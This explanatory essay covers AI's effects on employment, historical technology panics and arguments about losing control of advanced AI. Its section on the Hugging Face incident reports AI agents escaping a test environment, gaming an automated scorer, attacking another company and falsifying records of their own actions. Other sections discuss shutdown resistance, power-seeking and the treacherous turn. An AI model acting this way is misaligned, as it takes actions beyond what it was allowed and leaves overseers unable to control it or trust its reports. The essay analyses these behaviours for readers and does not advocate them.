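Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety* (2015) makes the same comparison between workers and horses in response to Mokyr and colleagues, who had predicted that most workers would still have useful tasks in an economy with far more automation. Someone could have made the same prediction about horses a century ago, because the standard argument that cheaper production creates demand elsewhere applies equally to horses and workers. But the American horse population peaked around the 1910s and then fell sharply, because an additional horse was no longer worth the cost of its feed.

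Equitable Growth also explains why people escaped this fate. Looms and steam engines replaced muscles and fingers, but each machine needed a human brain to control it. AI is the first technology that competes with people for that role. If that is right, AI differs in kind from earlier machines, and their history is weaker evidence about AI than it seems.

The comparison is limited because people, unlike horses, can retrain, vote and own the machines that replace them. A society could therefore, in principle, share out the income from machines. That would protect living standards, but it would not restore the jobs, and people without property would depend on others to vote for the sharing. People may also prefer a human nurse or priest even when a machine is cheaper.

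In a 2024 paper, *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model how AI could affect wages. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform every task people can. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines gradually become able to do more complex ones. In their model, wages can rise forever if there are always enough tasks that machines can't do, but collapse if human abilities have an upper limit and machines reach it.

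Wages may fall even before machines can do every task. Automation frees people to do the remaining tasks, but they need equipment and premises to do them. If automation outpaces investment, there is too little capital for the number of workers, as in Allen's explanation of Engels' pause. Wages recovered after that pause, but in Korinek and Suh's model they recover only if some tasks are left for people, and economic history can't show whether any will be.

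### The employment evidence in 2026

In May 2025 Dario Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite his forecast in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* as an example of the worry they wanted to check against data. The title refers to the birds that miners took underground because gas would affect them first. The three Stanford researchers suspected that AI might likewise affect young workers before others in the labour market.

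Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) updated the study in August with records up to June 2026 from ADP, a payroll company. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could help with or take over, and compared employment with its level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment grew by about 6 percent in the whole sample and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers in the exposed groups therefore had about 19 percent fewer jobs than if their employment had kept pace with that of young workers in the other groups (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers showed no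 comparable gap.

Employers hired fewer young workers rather than dismissing them more often. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use the AI model Claude to do a task for them, rather than to help them do it.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do not claim that AI caused the gap, and some of their checks weaken the case that it did. With no adjustments, employment of young workers grew 18 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth. When they adjusted for the share of workers in each occupation with degrees, the difference halved to 9 points. Something other than AI may have hurt graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. Or AI may be good at exactly what people learn in formal education, in which case the adjustment removes part of AI's own effect. The data do not show which explanation is right.

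The gap is also much smaller in national data. Between 2022 and 2024 it was 13.2 points in the ADP records but 2.2 points in the government's large American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the typical American firm.

#### Is remote work to blame?

Other economists blame remote work for the fall in entry-level hiring. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. They argue that beginners are harder to supervise and slower to learn at a distance, so firms that work remotely prefer experienced people. Fortune (2026) reports that entry-level hiring in these countries fell by 14 to 29 percent, while senior hiring rose by 5 to 21 percent.

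The jobs people can do from home are largely the jobs that AI can help with, such as software development and consulting, so the effects of remote work and AI are hard to separate. When each is analysed alone, high exposure to it predicts a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When Lambert and Schindler analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained and that of AI mostly disappeared. They caution that this result concerns only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025 and does not rule out large effects of AI on employment.

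The timing supports those who doubt that AI caused the fall in junior hiring. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the Harvard economist David Deming says that the fall began about six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Firms were also slow to adopt AI. Employ America cites a Census Bureau survey in which only 3.7 percent of firms reported using it in September 2023.

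Brynjolfsson and colleagues respond that exposed occupations lost ground even among jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. They also repeated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could on the payroll data, and AI exposure still predicted a falling share of young hires. They concede that exposed occupations boomed during the pandemic and began to lose that advantage after mid-2020. But these occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points below it. The end of the boom does not explain that further fall, though remote work might.

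The two causes may not be fully separable. According to Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the pandemic broke junior office jobs into standard tasks that a machine could read. On this account, remote work weakened beginners' position and made it easier for AI to weaken it further.

Unemployment figures do not settle the question either. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* argues that AI is probably not responsible for rising unemployment among young people, because it has risen both for those with degrees and for those without, even though graduates are much more likely to work in AI-exposed occupations. This argument is weaker if AI also affects non-graduate jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among occupations with few graduates, employment of young workers fell in the most exposed and rose in the least exposed.

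#### Europe

European results also conflict. Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026) compares two of them. In Germany, the ifo Institute found that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in highly exposed occupations had fallen by 14 percent since the third quarter of 2022, from about 279,000 to 239,000. Total employment rose by 1.8 percent in the most exposed occupations and fell by 6.4 percent in the least exposed.

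Eurofound, an EU agency, studied all 27 member states and found no disproportionate effect on young people. The share of newly hired young people who entered occupations with high AI use rose from 27.7 percent in 2019 to 30.3 percent in 2025. Hiring slowed after 2022, but by similar proportions for people under 30 and those aged 30 to 49. Eurofound counted everyone from 15 to 29 and classified occupations by how much workers use AI, whereas ifo looked at a narrower age group and at what AI could do. A problem confined to people in their early twenties could easily go unnoticed in the wider group.

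None of this shows which of the two outcomes in the worked example will occur, since they look identical at first. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), which separates existing firms from new entrants in American data since 1978, argues that job losses show up before job creation. This gives optimists a reason to expect better figures later, but it also means they cannot yet point to the new jobs. ADP's records would be slow to show those jobs because the data include few very small firms.

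### Technology panics

Commentators who argue from history about dangers other than lost work usually cite technology panics, in which public alarm about a new technology exceeds the evidence of harm. In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston concluded that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Later generations worried about comics, television and video games.

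The psychologist Amy Orben opens her 2020 article *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* with Preston's study. The title refers to Sisyphus, the king in Greek myth who must forever roll a boulder uphill. In her account, a new technology first alarms parents and the press. Politicians come under pressure and ask scientists for answers. The scientists start almost from scratch instead of building on research into the previous technology, and their results arrive too late to guide policy. By then people are worried about a newer technology, and the cycle begins again.

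Patrick Grady and Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, described a similar cycle in 2023 and applied it to generative AI. They expected fears to rise and then fade as people became familiar with the technology, and they urged governments not to rush to regulate.

Orben's article gives only limited support to the conclusion that fears of AI are mistaken. She shows that research on each new technology is slow and repetitive, not that each technology was harmless. If AI follows her cycle, politicians will again have to decide before the evidence is in, and they could be too lenient as easily as too strict. Calling the alarm about AI a "panic" also implies that it is excessive, which can't be established without first judging how strong the evidence of harm is. Once that has been judged, the historical comparison adds little.

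### How much should false alarms count?

Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, makes the question more precise. Let H mean that a technology will do serious harm and A that people raise an alarm about it. Then:

P(H | A) = P(A | H) × P(H) ÷ [P(A | H) × P(H) + P(A | not H) × P(not H)]

P(H) is the probability of harm before anyone has raised the alarm, and P(H | A) is the probability afterwards. The numbers below are invented.

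Suppose that 10 percent of new technologies do serious harm, and that people raise an alarm about 90 percent of those. If they also raise an alarm about 10 percent of harmless technologies, an alarm increases the probability that a technology is harmful from 10 to 50 percent, because 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5. If history shows that they raise an alarm about 60 percent of harmless technologies instead, that probability drops to 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.54), or about 14 percent.

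A record of false alarms can therefore lower the estimate a great deal, here from 50 to 14 percent. But it does not push the estimate below the original 10 percent, because even an unreliable alarm is slightly more likely when the danger is real. People who say that AI must be safe because the public always panics are claiming more than the record supports. The record only gives them a reason to ignore the alarm and look for other evidence.

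The starting figure of 10 percent depends on the reference class, which is the set of past cases used to infer how likely a new case is to turn out the same way. Even with the same rates of alarm, different classes lead to very different answers.

| Reference class | Harm before the alarm | Harm after the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Media such as radio and comics | 2% | 3% |
| New technologies in general | 10% | 14% |
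| Industrial chemicals | 30% | 39% |

AI belongs to several classes at once. A chatbot that children talk to for hours resembles television in some ways, AI in an office resembles earlier office machines, and a system that can plan and act without supervision resembles none of the usual examples. There is no neutral rule for choosing the correct class, so two people can use the formula correctly and still disagree.

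Direct evidence about AI can outweigh all of this. Evidence nine times as likely to appear if the danger is real as if it is not would raise an estimate of 14 percent to about 60 percent, while evidence equally strong in the other direction would lower the same estimate to about 2 percent.

Human extinction is a special case because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction of it. We would therefore see only failed predictions whether the risk had been tiny or considerable.

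### Alarms that were right

Lewis's list of false alarms omits warnings that proved correct. In 1924 several refinery workers in New Jersey died after exposure to tetraethyl lead, which oil companies had begun adding to petrol to make engines run smoothly. The physiologist Yandell Henderson warned the following year that leaded petrol would poison people so gradually that it would be in use almost everywhere before the public noticed. American officials allowed it anyway. The United States began to phase it out only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

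The ozone layer is a happier example. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases from spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to phase out the gases. The layer is now recovering.

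Unlike most complaints about radio or comics, both warnings described a mechanism that other scientists could test. The loudness of the complaints would not have shown which alarms were true.

A correct warning can also look false if people act on it and prevent the harm. If governments had acted early enough to prevent the ozone hole, someone would probably now cite it as a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing computers that might have failed at the start of 2000, and people still argue about how much of that work was necessary. Lewis mocks a 1964 prediction of famine, but plant breeders and governments worked hard to raise harvests in the years that followed.

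Another of Lewis's examples is doubtful. He contrasts a pundit's 2019 warning that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions with a Covid-19 death toll of 7 million over three years, which is roughly the number of officially reported deaths. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused nearly 15 million deaths, directly or indirectly, in its first two years. Lewis also accepts that nuclear weapons posed a real existential threat, so by his own account at least one alarm about technology was justified.

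### Leo XIV's use of the comparison

People who worry about AI use the industrial comparison too. On 10 May 2025, Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals that he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* addressed workers' conditions during the first great industrial revolution. He described AI as part of another industrial revolution, with new challenges for human dignity, justice and labour.

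Leo XIII defended private property and did not ask anyone to abandon machines, but he insisted on a living wage and the right to form associations. The Vatican had already applied this kind of reasoning to AI in January 2025, under Pope Francis, in the doctrinal note *Antiqua et Nova*, which covers work, education, warfare and deepfakes. In a message to a conference on AI in Rome that June, Leo XIV added a concern that AI might affect children's intellectual and neurological development.

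Leo XIV and Lewis agree that AI resembles the machines of the 19th century. Lewis concludes that regulation would mostly do harm, while Leo XIV thinks workers in that period needed protection and waited a long time for it. Most of the handloom weavers had died by the time *Rerum Novarum*, Leo XIII's encyclical on labor, appeared in 1891.

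## Why do some argue that people could lose control of advanced AI?

The Luddites and the Swing rioters feared what employers would do with machines. Beginning in 1863, some writers feared instead that machines would one day escape human control, and their successors now warn of losing control of AI. Either mass unemployment or loss of control could happen without the other.

### From Butler to Bostrom

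In June 1863, a Christchurch newspaper printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by Samuel Butler, then a sheep farmer in New Zealand. Butler described machines as a new kingdom of life. He argued that people, by choosing which machines to improve, did for them what natural selection had done for animals. People were also giving machines a "self-regulating, self-acting power" that he believed would one day serve as an intellect. Eventually, he wrote, people would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He thought the machines would probably treat people well, because they would need people to feed and repair them.

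Butler's letter is at least half a joke. He finds a vestigial organ on his tobacco pipe, and he ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. He complains that more and more people spend their lives tending machines. He does not fear unemployment, which is nearly the opposite problem.

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, referred to Butler in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory". He expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and eventually take control. He based this prediction on the machines' ability and did not suppose that they would be hostile. In a radio talk the same year, he considered whether people could keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments.

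In a 1950 book, the mathematician Norbert Wiener predicted that automation would cause unemployment worse than that of the 1930s. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) raised a separate concern, that machines can act faster than people can understand them. Programs that learned to play draughts could already beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. People might eventually work out how such a machine had reached its decisions, but perhaps only long after it had finished.

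An off switch does not solve this problem, because people need to know when to use it. Wiener compared people who lack this knowledge to patients with ataxia, whose muscles work but who fall over because their bodies do not tell them what position they are in. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before the owner learned that he should have stopped it. A machine trained on war games could likewise win a nuclear war on points while destroying the country it was defending. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a machine they cannot interrupt had better be sure that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

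I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing as a wartime codebreaker, added a reason to expect the change to be abrupt. Good (1966) opened *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* by claiming that human survival depended on the early building of an ultraintelligent machine, which he defined as one that far surpasses any person in all intellectual activities. In his best-known passage, quoted by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, he argued that designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design a better one, which could do the same again, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion". People would never need to invent anything else, provided that the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

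Good (1962) had already noticed that a selfish machine might not want to replace itself with a much better one. He thought people could avoid this problem by letting the machine improve itself, for example by growing larger. He also hoped that there would eventually be only one such machine, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned scattered warnings about losing control of AI into a systematic argument in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) identifies the two claims that such arguments often depend on. The orthogonality thesis holds that a system could combine any level of intelligence with any final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different final goals lead to similar intermediate ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources.

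### The argument step by step

Put together, the argument runs:

- AI systems may come to exceed people in most abilities.
- Their goals may differ from those that their developers intended.
- Most goals give a system reason to gain power and avoid shutdown.
- By the time people see what is wrong, they may be unable to correct it.

#### Greater ability

Good's intelligence explosion depends on how quickly each machine can design the next. As an invented example, suppose the first new generation takes 12 months. If each later generation takes half as long as the one before (12 months, 6, 3 and so on), any number of generations will arrive within two years. If each is so much harder to design that it takes twice as long (12 months, 24, 48 and so on), the fifth will arrive after 31 years.

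The main weakness of Good's passage is that it does not show which case is realistic. AI research needs experiments, computer chips and electricity as well as clever designers, and even a cleverer designer has to wait for an experiment to finish. However, the argument that people could lose control does not require an explosion. Steady progress past human ability would be enough, though it would give people more time to react.

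#### Different goals

Bostrom's best-known example is a superintelligent system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Without any malice, it might kill people to stop them from switching it off, or use their bodies as raw material.

Bostrom's paperclip thought experiment shows that a highly intelligent system with a harmful goal is possible, but not that anyone is likely to build one. Developers do not choose goals at random, and language models learn from human writing. They can explain that a person who asks for paperclips does not want anyone to die for them. Bostrom's defenders reply that a system can understand what people want without being motivated by it. If training rewards a model for passing tests, it may learn to pass them by any available means, which is close to what its developers wanted but not the same.

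In 2022, the philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected that the argument that people could lose control of AI changes the meaning of "intelligence" partway through. In their view, a system that surpasses people in everything should also be better at reflecting on whether its goals make sense, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns only skill at achieving a given goal. This is a real gap in the argument, but it may not make AI much safer, since a system that was only very skilled at achieving bad goals would still be dangerous.

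#### Power and shutdown

A system can achieve little once someone switches it off, and more money and computing power help with almost any project. Kasirzadeh gives an example attributed to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a system seizes the Earth's resources to build supercomputers so that it can prove a mathematical conjecture.

Such reasoning fits a system with an open-ended goal much better than one with a limited task. A program that has to translate one page has little use for a power station. Some researchers have also shown that a system could have a reason to accept shutdown. In their "off-switch game" of 2016, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues imagined a robot that wants to do what a person wants but is unsure what that is. Let U be the value to the person of the robot's plan. The robot has three options:

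- Carry out the plan, with expected value E[U].
- Switch itself off, with value 0.
- Let the person decide, with expected value E[max(U, 0)], because the person will stop the plan only if U is negative.

Letting the person decide is never worse than the other options. If the plan has a 60 percent chance of being worth 10 and a 40 percent chance of being worth −10, carrying it out is worth 2 on average. Letting the person decide is worth 6 on average, because the person blocks the plan when it would be harmful.

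The result assumes that the person judges correctly and that the robot shares the person's interests, which is the point in dispute. If the robot becomes certain that its plan is good, it gains nothing by asking. The game therefore shows that resistance to shutdown can be avoided in principle, but not how to train a real system to avoid it.

#### Correction that comes too late

Critics of the last step expect weaker AI systems to fail visibly before any system is strong enough to do irreparable harm. AI developers could learn from these failures, as engineers learned from crashes how to build safer aircraft.

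Bostrom argues that a weak AI system whose goals conflict with those of its developers does best to behave well until it is strong enough to act on its own goals, a shift he calls the treacherous turn. If so, good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of safety. But this also makes the theory harder to test, because both good and bad behaviour fit it. Evidence about what a system is doing internally, or about how it behaves when it has no sign that anyone is watching, would be more informative.

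This version of the argument succeeds only if all four steps hold. If each step has a 50 percent chance of holding, given the steps before it, the chance that all four hold is about 6 percent (0.5⁴). If each has a 90 percent chance, it is about 66 percent (0.9⁴). Moderate disagreements about the individual steps can therefore lead to a very large disagreement about the danger.

### One disaster or many

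Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute are among those who consider loss of control most likely. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers grow modern AI systems through training rather than designing them piece by piece, and so cannot choose exactly what goals the systems will end up with. They do not claim to know how a superintelligent system would defeat humanity, but they compare the situation to playing against a chess program, where a person can't predict the program's moves but can predict that it will win.

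They also think people would get only one attempt, because developers can test safety methods on systems too weak to escape, but the methods have to work on the first system strong enough to do so. They therefore want an international ban. Much of their case depends on how different that first dangerous system would be from earlier ones. If ability grew in small steps, the last safe system would be a good guide to the first dangerous one, and "one attempt" would be too pessimistic.

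Kasirzadeh calls this kind of scenario decisive, because one abrupt event decides humanity's fate. She proposes an accumulative alternative, in which many smaller harms weaken societies until another shock causes a collapse they can't recover from.

Her illustration is set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos have made rational public discussion almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. The blackouts crash markets that were already unstable, and riots break out among people who no longer trust any source of information. Governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

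| | Decisive | Accumulative |
|---|---|---|
| Source | One superintelligent system | Many AI systems, each doing limited harm |
| Spread | The system reaches almost every part of society | Harms spread through particular sectors and reinforce each other |
| Final stage | The system overpowers people | A shock brings down weakened societies |
| Must AI have goals of its own? | Yes | No |
| Suggested remedy | Central control of development, as with nuclear weapons | Separate bodies that monitor each sector and share data |

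The accumulative version avoids most of the objections to Bostrom's argument, since it requires neither a superintelligence nor a system that resists shutdown. Job loss also returns, as one of several harms that make a society fragile. (A related worry, that people could lose influence gradually through institutions that seem to work well, belongs to the later discussion of institutions.)

The weak point of Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is its claim that the collapse would be permanent. She acknowledges that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, but replies that the modern world is far more connected, and cites Covid-19, which disrupted economies everywhere. Economies also recovered from Covid-19, though, partly because connected countries could share vaccines. Connection explains how a collapse could become worldwide, but it doesn't explain why nobody could rebuild afterwards.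 She also doesn't say where the critical thresholds lie, which makes it hard to know what evidence would count against her hypothesis.

### How the warning reached the public

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should give the risk of extinction from AI the same kind of priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most influential AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

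In Entman's terms, the statement defines a problem and judges it urgent, but names no cause or particular remedy. Someone could sign it out of worry about uncontrollable AI or about terrorists using obedient AI to design a virus. It is good evidence that prominent researchers took extinction seriously, but much weaker evidence that they accepted Bostrom's argument.

In October 2025, a Future of Life Institute statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence. It was more specific about this remedy than about the danger. Its preamble lists people becoming economically obsolete, losses of freedom and control, threats to national security, and possible extinction. The statement thus gives both job loss and loss of control, which Wiener had treated separately, as reasons for the ban. The signatories ranged from Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, to Susan Rice, Barack Obama's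 national security adviser.

In July 2026, AI company employees appealed to the US government in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". People can want the government to have the means to slow AI development without believing that catastrophe is likely, because those means have to exist before anyone needs them.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic echoed their title in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Amodei also wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to contribute to their own improvement. This could be the start of Good's intelligence explosion, or the ordinary automation of research, with each gain harder to achieve than the last.

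### The Hugging Face incident

Seventeen days before Amodei's essay appeared, outside researchers published an investigation of what happened when OpenAI tested its AI agents' hacking abilities that July. The agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers.

Two researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 went on to take part in the attack.

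Many of the agents had accidentally been given impossible tasks, and they looked for ways to trick the automated scorer into passing them anyway. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported in July that the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal solutions. But METR later found that they already had a way to produce the answers and seemed to want mainly to learn how the scorer worked. They expected it to check how they had obtained each answer. METR understands that OpenAI never added this check, so the attack was probably unnecessary even for cheating.

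Some agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, but they joined in anyway. They also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found small falsifications in about 7 percent of the records it evaluated.

OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible for the breach, which The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI employees found the clues in their own logs only on the weekend of 18 and 19 July.

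The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI set the terms of METR's investigation and limited it to about a week of a two-month episode. OpenAI's own report covers the whole period in less depth. METR took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, and it relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records. Its chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, told The Indian Express that this automated analysis was "very credulous" about the rogue agents' reasoning.

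### Loss of control or poor test security?

The Decoder calls the incident the most serious documented loss of control over an AI system. For several days the agents acted against the interests of both companies, and OpenAI could not correct them because it did not know what they were doing, which is Wiener's problem of the missing information. The Decoder also cites a Bloomberg report that the agents completed in a few hours an attack that would have taken a skilled human hacker weeks.

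The same facts also support a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI ran a dangerous test carelessly. It was testing the agents' ability to hack and had removed the usual safeguards, assuming the agents could not get out. The Decoder, citing Reuters, adds that OpenAI did not monitor its test system by default and had already seen warning signs, including an agent's notes on how to get around internal restrictions. On this view, the incident resembles a laboratory leak, and the remedy is stronger containment and closer supervision.

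Better security might well have prevented this attack, but weak security does not explain why the agents tried to get out. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents from several major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions. One company's careless test can't account for all of those. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) cites researchers who say that better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

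The incident supports some steps of the argument more than others. The agents pursued a passing score by means that OpenAI had never authorised, which is strong evidence that training can produce goals developers did not intend. They also sought access and hid evidence because doing so helped them pursue that score, much as the instrumental convergence thesis predicts. But METR found no general attempt to survive or gain lasting power. Some agents risked failing their own task by taking part in experiments to gather information for the others, which is hard to reconcile with a simple drive for self-preservation.

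The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish. Nobody at OpenAI had yet connected the agents with the attack, so the way it ended is weak evidence of whether people could have stopped agents that were trying to continue.

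## What do the optimists argue?

A person can accept everything METR found about the Hugging Face attack and still want companies to develop AI quickly. Optimists usually rely on one or more of four arguments:

- AI will bring large gains in health, science and income.
- Delay costs lives, because people will die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure.
- If one country slows down, a rival state will take the lead.
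- Regulation protects large firms from smaller competitors.

People can accept one of these arguments without accepting the others. For example, a doctor may expect AI to transform medicine but still want it developed slowly, while the owner of a small software firm may fear regulation without expecting AI to produce medical breakthroughs.

Accelerationists combine all four into a case for developing AI as fast as possible. The best known is Marc Andreessen, co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies. In June 2023 he replied to the main fears about AI in *Why AI Will Save the World*, and he published his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that October.

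### Four reasons to go faster

Andreessen credits human intelligence with science, medicine and the rise in living standards, and argues that if AI adds to that intelligence, everything that depends on it should improve. He imagines a patient tutor for every child and a capable assistant for every scientist. His manifesto goes further. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) quotes his belief that there is no material problem, even one that technology created, "that cannot be solved with more technology". This is a statement of faith, whereas Dario Amodei of Anthropic has made a more specific forecast about medicine, discussed below.

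The manifesto also contains the bluntest version of the argument against delay. As Fortune (2023) reported, Andreessen wrote that any slowing of AI will cause deaths, and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". Another article in Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and whether the lives that AI might end should count too. The first question is only partly fair. Few people want to stop a program that reads X-rays, but the systems that might speed up all of medical research are general ones, and a pause on training the most capable models would delay them. The second question is harder for Andreessen to answer, because he counts only the deaths that delay would cause.

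The rival state in Andreessen's argument is China, whose government, he writes, sees AI as a means of controlling its population and intends to spread that model abroad. He considers Chinese dominance the greatest risk, and his strategy is "We win, they lose." This is a strong argument against one country slowing down alone, but a much weaker one against both slowing down together. If each government would slow down once it could check that the other had done so, the rivalry is a reason to negotiate. The argument also depends on the winner being able to control what it has built, because a winner that can't would only be the first to face the danger.

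Regulation can favour large firms because much of its cost is fixed. A compulsory audit costing £5 million a year would take half the budget of a company that spends £10 million, but only 0.05 percent of the budget of one that spends £10 billion. Andreessen cites the Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed in 2010 to prevent another banking crisis, and notes that the banks then thought too big to fail are now much larger. The banks might have grown without the act, so their size does not prove his point. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers, for instance with a computing-power threshold like the one the Future of Life Institute suggested for its pause. But a start-up building the most capable models would still have to pay for the audit.

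### Andreessen's answers to five fears

Andreessen's essay deals with five fears: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society, take all the jobs, worsen inequality and help bad people do bad things. He rejects all of them except the last.

He calls the idea that AI might decide to kill people a category error. AI is mathematics and code, he writes, and because it is not alive it has no goals. He says it will not come to life "any more than your toaster will". But a system does not have to be alive for people to lose control of it. A chess program isn't alive, yet it moves towards checkmate. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems to get a passing score, and the break-in affected the company in much the same way whether or not they "wanted" to do it.

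The scholar Alan Jacobs, who published an annotated copy of the essay, points out that Andreessen describes AI as infinitely compassionate when he promises benefits and as mere code when he dismisses dangers. Jacobs also sees no plausible way for AI to kill everyone, but he thinks Andreessen never gave a reason for that view.

Andreessen makes a better point when he asks what would falsify the warning and how anyone would know that the danger was getting close. This is a fair complaint about Bostrom's treacherous turn, which is hard to test. It applies less well to specific claims, such as the prediction that agents will hide evidence when that helps them, because an investigation can find that they did not.

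Marc Andreessen responds to the fear that AI will ruin society through hate speech and misinformation by changing the subject to censorship. He accepts that every country bans some speech, but argues from his experience of social media that once restrictions exist, governments and activists will keep demanding more. He may be right, but this is an objection to one remedy and leaves open whether the harm is real. He also expects AI to become "the control layer for everything in the world", which seems like a good reason to worry about both the activists and the companies that own it.

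He argues that fears of job losses rest on the lump of labour fallacy, and he cites the historical record of automation, which supports him on total employment but not on what happened to particular trades. He also considers the harder case in which AI replaces all human labour. He writes that productivity would soar, prices would fall to almost nothing, and entrepreneurs would create new industries that employed both people and AI. If AI then took those jobs too, he argues, the cycle would repeat and everyone would be richer still.

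This doesn't fit his own account of wages, in which employers pay workers according to what they add to production. If a machine does the same work for £1 an hour, no employer will pay a person £10 for it. Cheap goods help people who have some income, and a person with only labour to sell might have none. Land would not become cheap, because machines can't make more of it.

Andreessen responds to the fear that AI will increase inequality by arguing that the owner of a technology earns most by selling it to everybody. Tesla began with an expensive sports car and moved on to cheaper cars, and anyone can use good chatbots for free. He is probably right that customers will get much of the benefit. But his argument is about who can use AI, and the fear is mostly about who will receive the income from it. He says himself that selling cars to a wide market made Elon Musk the richest man in the world,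 so a widely sold product can still concentrate income.

He agrees that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. He does not think a ban could work, because AI is "the easiest material in the world to come by" and enforcing one would require a tyranny that watched every computer. He would instead enforce existing laws and use AI for defence, for example to detect cyberattacks or to prove with cryptographic signatures that a video is real.

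This is Andreessen's most practical answer, and the part about defence deserves more attention than the rest of the essay usually gets. Defence works best where defenders can act quickly. A company can repair its software in hours, whereas a new vaccine takes months to develop and distribute, and the threat of prison will not deter a terrorist who expects to die. Restricting the most capable models would not require watching every computer, because training them takes enormous numbers of specialised chips in large data centres. Andreessen's claim that AI is easy to obtain is also hard to reconcile with his hope that America can dominate it, since no country can keep AI from China if everyone can have it.

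### Baptists and bootleggers

Andreessen also explains why people warn about AI, using the economist Bruce Yandle's 1983 phrase "bootleggers and Baptists". When the United States banned alcohol in the 1920s, Baptists supported the ban because they sincerely believed that drink was destroying society. Bootleggers profited from it because it removed their legal competitors. In Andreessen's version, the Baptists are people who truly fear an AI catastrophe, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would profit if regulation kept out new competitors. He also counts many paid safety researchers among the bootleggers. The Baptists are naive, he writes, so the bootleggers usually get what they want.

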